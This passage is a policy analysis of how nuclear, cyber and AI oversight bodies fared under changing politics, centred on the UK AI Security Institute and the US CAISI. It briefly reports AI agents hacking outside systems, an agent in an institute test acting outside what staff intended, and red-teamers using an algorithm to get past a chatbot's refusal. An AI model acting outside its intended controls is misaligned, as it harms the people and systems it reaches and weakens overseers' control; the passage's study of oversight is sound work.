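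### The Nuclear Security Summits

President Obama began the Nuclear Security Summits in Washington in 2010, and others followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. According to Kile's *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security*, leaders from 52 countries attended the 2016 summit, 35 of them heads of state or government. The summits were not based on a treaty, and their influence came from the attendance of so many leaders.

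Governments came with pledges to act at home, such as by tightening security at nuclear sites, because a president or prime minister who planned to attend needed something to announce. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Some reflections on nuclear security diplomacy* cites an expert who thought this need had led some countries to write their first national nuclear security policy.

Smaller groups of countries also made joint commitments, which could go further than anything all 52 would have agreed to. In the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Countering Nuclear Smuggling* (2016), one group promised to strengthen its members' defences against smuggling. The suggested measures included a national team linking police, intelligence officers and technical experts.

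The communiqué of the Nuclear Security Summit (2016) ended the summit series "in this format" and handed its work to five standing organisations. These were the United Nations, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), INTERPOL and two coalitions of governments, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism and the Global Partnership against weapons of mass destruction. The summit adopted an action plan for each. A Nuclear Security Summit (2016) joint statement, signed by 39 governments, created a Nuclear Security Contact Group of senior officials. World Nuclear News' *Leaders pledge to build on security summit series* reported that the group was to meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference.

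The action plans had a weakness from the start because the summit countries made up only part of each organisation's membership. They could promise to support certain steps as members, but they could not tell the organisation what to do. In *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans*, a paper for the IAEA's 2020 conference on nuclear security, the Harvard researchers Roth and Bunn found that the plans largely endorsed work that was already planned or under way, and that the organisations had carried out only a fraction of the new items.

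Summit participants had counted on the IAEA to take the leading role. But spending by its nuclear security division fell from €38 million in the 2016–17 fiscal year to €24 million two years later. It continued its peer reviews, in which foreign experts examine how a country protects its nuclear sites, but did not expand them. Some IAEA members had not been invited to the summits and objected to an agenda they had not helped set.

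The IAEA's ministerial conferences did not replace the summits either. At the conference later in 2016, ministers read five-minute statements and held no real discussion. Countries made no major new commitments, and the final declaration was weaker than the one from 2013. Roth and Bunn saw the same lack of discussion at the 2020 conference. The Contact Group kept meeting and gained a few members, but it made slow progress without pressure from leaders or deadlines.

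INTERPOL did better because its staff had helped shape its plan around work they already hoped to do. They used the plan to guide that work and to show that it had high-level support, and by 2020 INTERPOL appeared to have completed many of the steps.

The most durable result was a treaty amendment. In 2005 governments agreed to extend the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material to cover peaceful nuclear material in domestic use and storage, as well as sabotage of nuclear facilities. The amendment took effect shortly after the 2016 summit, once enough countries had ratified it. Another 20 countries had joined by December 2019, bringing the total to 123.

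The amendment also required a conference in 2021 to review how countries were carrying it out, so governments had a reason to return to the subject after the summits ended. But many of the countries that had promised to press for regular reviews, including the United States, were reluctant to support further ones. The summits were only partly responsible for the amendment, since governments had agreed on its text five years before the first summit.

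The end of the summits does not fully explain the loss of momentum. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and then suspended nearly all its nuclear security cooperation with the United States. The summits' founder left office in January 2017. Follow-through would probably have weakened somewhat even with a fifth summit. Still, the uneven results support the prediction that agreements last where others have built something around them. The amendment bound countries by law, and INTERPOL had staff who wanted to carry out its plan. The pressure for new national pledges came from the summits themselves, so it ended when they did.

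Like the nuclear summits, the AI summits began with leaders in attendance and voluntary promises, but two differences make their results harder to hand on. When the nuclear summits began, the IAEA had been working for decades and the convention was already in force. AI had no comparable international agency in 2023, so governments had to create successors while the summits were still going on. Governments are also responsible for protecting the nuclear material in their own countries, whereas many promises about frontier models depend on private companies. Governments could still copy the nuclear summits' planned ending, which lets organisers choose who takes over the work while leaders are still paying attention.

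### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In December 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had entered US government networks through software made by SolarWinds. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order that called for a board to study major cyber incidents. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, managed and funded it, according to MeriTalk. The board brought together government officials and private experts. It was loosely modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, but it had no power to make anyone cooperate.

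The board never investigated SolarWinds. In testimony to a Senate committee titled *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, Herr (2024) suggested two possible reasons. A review might have embarrassed the government, or been impractical without the power to demand evidence.

It did complete three other reviews. One dealt with a flaw in Log4j, software used in a huge number of systems, and another with a hacking group called Lapsus$. The best known examined a 2023 Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. The attackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025). The board concluded in March 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticised the company's security culture.

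Microsoft had no duty to respond, but its president accepted responsibility for every problem in the report, and its chief executive told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, presents these responses as proof of the board's worth. He is not neutral, since he led the team that drafted the executive order and later sat on the board, but Microsoft's response was public. The federal communications regulator also cited the board when it adopted rules against phone number hijacking.

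Several people saw the danger of leaving the board without a statute. In April 2023 DHS proposed one in *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023). In January 2024 Herr told the Senate that the work needed a body protected from "government turnover". The board still had no statute when it began its fourth review, of a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon that had broken into American telephone companies.

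On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed all the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board. Its memo, quoted in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board's Salt Typhoon review was at an early stage, and a former member told Axios (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025) that any new members would probably have to start again.

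The department dismissed the members of all its other advisory committees at the same time, so the memo is weak evidence that anyone singled out the board. A small body can still disappear in a mass dismissal without anyone weighing its value.

The administration left in force the section of Biden's order that created the board. Troy Edgar, the nominee for deputy secretary at the department, promised senators that the board would return "at the right time", MeriTalk reported. In May 2025 four Democratic senators asked the department to bring it back quickly, in a letter published by Sen. Mark Warner's office (*Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). They credited the board with a SolarWinds review that it never carried out, which suggests that even its defenders were not fully familiar with its work.

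The board was an extreme case of hollowing out, with a legal basis but no members. It was still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft's email service, the aviation authority, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency all had serious failures within six days. Officials linked none of the failures to hackers, so the board might not have had reason to investigate. But Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, found that the affected organisations were largely left to investigate themselves.

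Of the three institutions, the board is the closest match for the AI bodies that rest on an order or a ministerial decision. It was new, worked on technical dangers, relied on companies' goodwill and lost its members when the other party took office. But those members had other jobs, so one memo was enough to dismiss them, whereas an AI institute has full-time specialists, computing equipment and agreements with developers. Dismantling an institute would take a minister longer, and more people would notice, but the minister could still change its instructions in a day.

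The board also had trouble with the companies it relied on. During the Salt Typhoon intrusion, some victims worried that CISA would give the board information they had shared in confidence. Greene, who was working at CISA, spent weeks assuring them that it would not. He now considers the board's close tie to CISA perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. An AI institute could face the same problem if it tested models with a developer's cooperation and also investigated that developer's accidents.

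A statute might have slowed the cyber board's end, but it gave the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board only limited protection. This independent agency checks whether counter-terrorism programmes respect people's rights. By statute, the president appoints its five members for six-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. Early in his second term, Trump fired the Democratic members. One Republican remained, and without a quorum of three the board could no longer issue reports in its own name. Its staff could still publish some of their work, which the cyber board could not do.

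AI incidents have revived interest in an investigative board. In September 2026, after AI agents from several companies had hacked outside systems, Senator Ed Markey proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The board would have technical staff and the power to summon witnesses (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). It would also study near misses, in which an unauthorised attack by an AI agent almost succeeded. In November, members of both parties backed a bill for a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

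Markey's bill would give the cyber board the legal powers it lacks and a firmer legal basis. But its membership rules are very similar to the privacy board's, with five members confirmed by the Senate and no more than three from one party. The main difference is that the cyber board's members would serve terms a year shorter.

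## The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute is the AI body closest to the small advisory office that the seven predictions describe. Ministers set it up without a statute, nobody has to follow its advice, and some of the harms it studies may never happen. It has also been through a change of governing party, which is when the American cyber board lost its members.

### From taskforce to institute

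In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that summer, and by September ministers were calling it the Frontier AI Taskforce. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, Sunak made it a permanent body and renamed it the AI Safety Institute.

In the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, officials gave several reasons for doing this work inside government. Companies researched the safety of their own models, but without a common standard. Only a government could run tests that draw on secret national security information. Ministers also needed to understand AI better before they could make effective rules for it. National security was therefore part of the case for the institute from the beginning, well before it was renamed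 the AI Security Institute.

When Labour won the election of July 2024, it had a reason to keep the institute, even though the Conservatives had created it. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and a body that knew how to test those models would be useful for that. In November 2024 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, said that he planned to write the companies' voluntary testing agreements into law and to give the institute more independence from ministers. Three months later, the government instead renamed the institute.

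### What changed with the name

When the institute opened, the government gave it a broad remit, from biased systems and misinformation to the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI. On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) stressed national security and protecting citizens from crime. He also tied the institute to the government's growth plans, arguing that Britain could not have the prosperity it expected from AI unless it dealt with the risks.

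The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* describes the partnership as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. The group considers such uses dangerous in themselves, partly because frontier models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

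Sixteen months later, most of the older work was still on the institute's list. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute gave seven examples of its research areas on its website. Three of them concern loss of control:

- alignment, or how reliably AI systems behave as intended
- control, or how people can oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned
- autonomy, which includes whether a system can do its own AI research, copy itself or manipulate people

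Two more areas, human influence and the resilience of society, continue part of the original interest in social harms, though bias is not among the areas listed. The other two are cyber misuse and the safeguards that companies build into their models.

A list of topics doesn't show how much effort goes into each, but funding for alignment research clearly grew after the renaming. In July 2025 the institute and outside partners launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The grants may not lead to publications for years, but the new funding makes it unlikely that the government wanted to abandon this research.

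The renaming therefore only partly redirected the institute. It dropped one subject and gave two others priority, while research on loss of control continued. The institute may also have lost some potential allies, because groups that campaign against discrimination by AI systems had one less reason to defend it. The security services gained a reason to do so. This fits the fourth prediction reasonably well, since the institute's task moved closer to the interests of an organised supporter.

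### A long settlement that shrank

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the institute as one of its directorates. In the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, the government gave the institute £240 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the money came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme mainly intended to spread the use of AI and build up British AI companies.

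That October DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures. The institute had £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and would get £60 million in each of the next four. The cut in the first year was 9%, and a flat budget then loses value as prices rise. If inflation runs at a constant rate *i*, then *n* years after 2025/26 the budget is worth, in 2025/26 prices,

£60 million / (1 + *i*)^*n*

The table gives the results for two assumed rates, in millions of pounds.

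| | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned budget in cash | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Value at 2% inflation | 66 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| Value at 3% inflation | 66 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 54.9 | 53.3 |

The institute's funding would buy 16% less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26 if inflation is 2%, and 19% less if it is 3%. DSIT described the funding as enough "to maintain current operations", which looks optimistic because the institute has to compete with AI companies for staff.

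DSIT's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation over the same period. Only two of the nine organisations and programmes in its plans, the institute and Britain's contribution to EU research programmes, would receive less cash in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The EU contribution would fall largely because a temporary guarantee scheme was ending.

These plans are the best evidence of how much the government valued the institute while leaders' attention was elsewhere. Ministers kept the institute open and funded, but protected it less well than the space agency or the weather service. The institute could plan four years ahead and offer people jobs on that basis, whereas OTA had to secure its funding from Congress every year.

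Political attention returned soon after the institute's budget cut began. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and work on technical standards, equal to half of its four-year settlement. If ministers spread the money evenly over the three years from April 2027, the annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million, well above its level before the cut. The institute's American counterpart receives a small fraction of that.

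The staff numbers are less exact. The institute reported more than 100 technical staff in June 2026, and in October the AI minister referred to "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Neither figure includes policy and operations staff. Hogarth was still the chair in June, three years after he took over the taskforce, which had been renamed three times since then.

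### When attention returned

In May 2026, in a government building on Parliament Square, a New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make an anthrax weapon, according to the article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted in The Star. When the chatbot refused a direct request, they used their own algorithm to try to get round the refusal.

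Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities over its first three years by testing models before release. Developers credited such work in their published notes on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable.

Ministers used the institute's measurements too. In May it reported that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a more than fivefold increase each year. The newest models were well ahead of that trend. When the government had to explain the summer's incidents to Parliament, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, opened his account of the risk with this finding.

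One of those incidents happened at the institute itself, during a test in which staff had deliberately given AI agents access to the internet. An agent acted in ways they had not intended. The institute stopped all similar work, investigated and published the results. It then began to tighten its limits on internet access and to monitor tests as they ran, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. Narayan listed the incident alongside those at OpenAI and Anthropic and announced that the institute's work would continue, although an accident of this kind could have given opponents an excuse to cut the institute back.

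By November the institute was helping to set the prime minister's agenda. On the 29th its directors wrote to Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister, about the risks of AI that builds its own successors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they said they were highly uncertain. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to senior MPs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He then proposed four principles for international agreement, the first of which was human control.

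The institute kept its loss-of-control specialists through the quiet period, so the government had experts to consult when the subject became urgent, much as Leicht had hoped in 2024. If the institute had worked only on crime and cyberattacks in 2025, it could not have written that letter with much authority.

### Who has acted on its behalf

Many people benefit from the institute, but fewer have acted to protect it. Its most active supporter is the prime minister's office. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was already advising the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 she also became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to Burnham's new AI Taskforce, which is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham told MPs that the institute was "a global asset"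 and credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it. Praising an opponent's creation makes it easier for both parties to see the institute as their own, whereas Congress's new Republican majority never saw OTA that way.

Burnham has also given the institute more to do. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he offered its expertise to other countries and to AI companies, and promised that it would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Dropping the institute before then would embarrass the government, but this deterrent will weaken once the presidency ends.

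The security agencies also have good reason to want the institute to continue. Its interim director in June 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. By October, the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, was working with the institute on responding to incidents involving AI agents. These agencies have permanent budgets and access to ministers whatever the public mood, so they are the kind of organised user described in the third prediction.

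Newer government bodies may also become the institute's rivals. According to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), the Budget that carried the extra £120 million included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Another £70 million went to a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Some of this work is close to the institute's. A future chancellor seeking savings could call the institute's work duplication, as Packard did with OTA, or merge the institute into a body that works mainly on hacking.

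AI developers get expert scrutiny of their models and the chance to fix problems before release. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, offered a new British government laboratory that will look for biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models. None of that goes to the institute, which the companies have supported mostly by giving it access to their models.

Researchers who hold the institute's grants have a financial interest in its survival, but the grants are scattered across many projects and some run for only a short time. The users of Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models, are also scattered. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that they include several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States. Evaluators can compare results more easily if they all use the same tool, which could lock them into Inspect.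 But the code is open, so anyone could keep using it if the institute closed, and its popularity therefore gives less protection to the people who wrote it than to the software itself.

Companies that test AI systems could become a stronger source of political support for the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 12,500 jobs in the British industry that checks AI systems, and they want the institute to help it grow by setting requirements that firms must meet to win government contracts. Firms that depended on those requirements would have good reason to lobby for the institute, and also to push it towards standards that suit their business. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that this role goes beyond the institute's current remit and would need a deliberate political decision.

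There is more evidence that members of Parliament care about AI safety than that they would defend the institute. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham about the letter, sits on a committee that had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier. Members of both Houses had debated advanced AI the previous winter. These members would be the most likely to object if ministers tried to close the institute, but this has not yet been tested.

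Ordinary citizens have shown almost no sign of organising around the institute. In May 2025 someone started a petition asking Parliament to make it a statutory body with the power to test models before companies release them in Britain. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) recorded 15 signatures while the petition was open and projected a final total of 84. A petition needs 100,000 signatures before Parliament will consider it for debate. YouGov's polls had found millions of people worried about AI, but few would have known that the institute existed, let alone what its legal status was.

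### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to ensure US systems were secure first, "because they're American companies".

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Days before the request became public, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Neither company publicly defended the British tests, though Anthropic wrote when it announced Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to expand access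 to international partners.

The institute regained access after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on the Telegraph's reporting, says the Trump administration withdrew its request. The next day, ministers confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was testing the latest models, following work with the developers and the US government.

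The quick reversal suggests that somebody valued the tests enough to argue for them. The British government certainly did, and the developers may have done so in private. But while the developers were happy to work with the institute when it caused them little trouble, they were not prepared to quarrel openly with their own government over it. Fitting British tests into their release schedules had not made those tests hard to skip.

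During those 17 days the institute had its staff, its money and the prime minister's backing, but it could not do the most valuable part of its job on new American models. No budget settlement could have prevented this. If the block, which was imposed from abroad, had lasted, it would have hollowed out the institute.

### Still no statute

In late 2026 the institute still had no legal power to make a company hand over a model, although Kyle had talked about such a power two years earlier. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote on 17 November that giving it that power would require legislation. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked that October whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

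One relevant law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, was still going through Parliament on 30 November. It sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers, extends them to data centres and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October ministers said they would explore adding protection against AI systems that escape human oversight, and ways of reporting near misses. As ministers had described the bill, its duties would fall mainly on the organisations that run important services. It would not make the institute a statutory body or entitle it to test anyone's model.

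Ministers have not ruled out going further. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", and Burnham's principles include checks by independent experts, who might work inside the AI companies. But for now Burnham is offering companies the institute's help, which they can decline.

The case that the institute is fragile rests on this legal position. One minister changed its remit in 2025 without needing a vote in Parliament, and another could do so again. The multi-year settlement protects the institute less than it appears to, because DSIT called its own figures a guide and kept the right to move money away from programmes it considered to be underperforming. Even the additional £120 million is one chancellor's decision, made at a time of unusual alarm.

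However, the institute has kept its original specialism through a change of governing party and a later change of prime minister within the new one. It did so without a statute, which OTA had but which did not save it. For protection, the institute has so far relied on being useful to people close to the prime minister and to agencies that every government needs. Such support can be stronger than a law while it lasts, but it depends on who holds a few jobs.

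A statute could give the institute a fixed purpose, so that a minister would have to persuade Parliament before dropping loss of control from its work. It could also require companies to submit their models before selling them in Britain. It would help less in a repeat of September 2026, because an American company facing a British law and a conflicting White House request could delay its British release. The institute would then have to wait for the model, as would everyone else in the country.

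## The US centre for testing AI models

The American counterpart of the British institute has had three names. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced it as the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. The centre continued its main work through 2025, when political leaders had little interest in AI risk, and its serious troubles began in 2026, as their interest returned.

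### An office built on spare money

During 2023 the Biden White House persuaded the leading AI companies to let the government test new models before release. The government then needed people who could design and run the tests. Congress had neither authorised nor funded an office for this, according to Reich (2025) in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*. Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025. He said the Commerce Department had funded it with "couch change", meaning money left over elsewhere in its budget. The department's semiconductor team was much larger because a law, the CHIPS Act, had created it.

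Stanford lent Reich to the government at no cost, under a law that lets universities and foundations pay for people to work in federal agencies. He was roughly the fifth person to join the centre, about five months after Harris's announcement. Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, started on the same day and took charge of the tests.

The companies did cooperate with the institute, and Reich thought their reasons for doing so would outlast any one president. They could tell the public that someone else was also testing their models, and outside tests might help protect them from liability if a model later caused a disaster. The institute's staff worried about their work being used this way. They tested for a few specific dangers and kept reminding people that they did not certify any model as safe.

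### What the new names changed

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that the centre would "enhance U.S. innovation", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The work changed less than his language suggested. The table compares Reich's description of the original tasks with the mission text in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A dash marks a subject that Reich did not mention.

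| Subject | Original institute | Mission text in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Make tests of capabilities and risks more scientific | Develop guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems |
| American models | Test them under voluntary agreements | Test them under voluntary agreements |
| Dangers named | Biological and chemical weapons, nuclear access, cyberattacks, autonomous replication | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
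| Foreign models | – | Compare them with American ones, track their adoption and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other countries | Spread safety practices and build an international network | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and ensure US dominance of standards |

The institute's central task, testing American models by agreement with their developers, did not change. The named dangers no longer include nuclear access or autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself without permission. The words "such as" leave room for them, but "demonstrable" discourages work on dangers that nobody has yet observed, and in 2025 many people considered loss of control one of these. Watermarks for AI-generated content, which the institute's first director had emphasised in 2024, are missing too.

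The international work changed the most. In November 2024 the institute helped launch a network of similar bodies to spread safety practices. Seven months later Lutnick told the institute to defend American companies against foreign rules, which redirected only part of its work. The new tasks on foreign models also gave the centre something to offer politicians who cared more about competition with China than about safety.

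On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the whole executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*, so the centre's third name is not evidence of a further change in its priorities. Its mission text still includes all the main tasks that Nextgov reported in June 2025.

### Who wanted it to survive

In early 2025 the institute looked easy to cut. Its director had left, along with a few others, and Reich feared that mass dismissals of probationary federal employees might unintentionally take much of its staff. But by March most of the staff remained, and as far as he knew no company had withdrawn from the testing arrangement. He thought the institute's narrow focus had helped, since Trump's officials had as much reason as Biden's to worry about biological weapons and automated cyberattacks.

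The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy, credited the centre's survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The group had an interest in describing the centre as popular. The claim about the public is doubtful, because few people are likely to have heard of the office. The claim about industry is easier to believe, because companies went on to sign new agreements with the centre and OpenAI later asked the government to strengthen it.

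In July 2025 the administration gave the centre a large share of the work in its AI Action Plan, the president's programme for American leadership in AI. The think tank IFP sorts these tasks into four groups: bringing AI experts into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring new models, and passing on the findings. The plan only makes recommendations, so it binds nobody, but it made the centre part of Trump's programme when it could easily have remained associated only with Biden's.

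The centre also found users inside the government. It evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and NIST lists an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, test AI systems before purchase. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year.

The renamed centre carried on testing AI models, although many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May 2026. On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs under Biden.

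According to the announcement, developers often supplied versions of a model with weakened safeguards or none, so that the testers could see what it was capable of. Experts from other agencies could take part through a taskforce that the centre ran, and some tests could take place in classified facilities. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

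Two and a half years after its improvised start, the office had a budget line, agreements with the leading developers and work that other agencies used. It had acquired these mostly while few leaders were paying attention to AI risk.

### April to November 2026

The centre's leadership was already unstable when it announced those agreements. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, but he lasted four days. Transformer reports that the White House intervened to remove him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. A Commerce official thanked Burns but explained only that the department had changed its mind (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The job went to Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term (MeriTalk, *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*).

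At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In May the Commerce Department removed a section about the new testing agreements from its website without explanation. The agreements seem to have continued, since Transformer's sources said testing went on as before.

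On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It calls for a framework in which developers can give the federal government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

The order also created a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop the tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", while the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

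Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The new arrangement has a reasonable case behind it, because the NSA knows a great deal about foreign hackers and the Treasury has to worry about what they could do to banks. Budd, a Republican, welcomed the NSA's expertise but wanted it used alongside the centre's. The case for relying on CISA was weaker in practice. IFP found that the agency still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, even though CISA helps defend critical infrastructure.

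A week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that officials including Cairncross had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect. They were worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre could still test models and work with other agencies. OpenAI had publicly called for a stronger centre the week before, but this had no immediate effect.

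A few days later the administration used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, and argues that conflicting aims and outside influence had damaged trust in the administration's oversight of AI. The June order had made early access voluntary, but a company that had just seen the government block a competitor's product would probably hesitate to refuse a request for early access to its own.

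The centre had little influence on the decision to use export controls, even though the Commerce Department formally made it. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on what the model could do and that his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Fall was trying to contribute technical findings, but much more powerful people with direct access to the president settled the matter. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) adds that Bessent's worries about the financial system had drawn Wiles in, and that Bessent and Cairncross had clashed.

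Fall resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce official as saying that the appointment was always temporary. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the centre. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems, ABC News reported.

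More of the government's AI work moved closer to the president that autumn. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported the new body in early October. Trump also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI czar. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

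By 8 November, two former officials had told ABC News that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed AI companies.

### What the centre stopped publishing

The centre has published research since news of the halt, so the ABC News story was too broad in also describing it as having stopped. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on the agency's website on 17 July, more than five weeks after that news. It covers a Chinese model that anyone can download. The testers judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable model of that kind when it came out in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The testers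 also found that it would help users develop ways to exploit security flaws, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

NIST's list of the centre's later news includes joint work with the British institute and an item on the next Chinese model in the series, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. In late November, the centre asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model, for example when trying to make a weapon.

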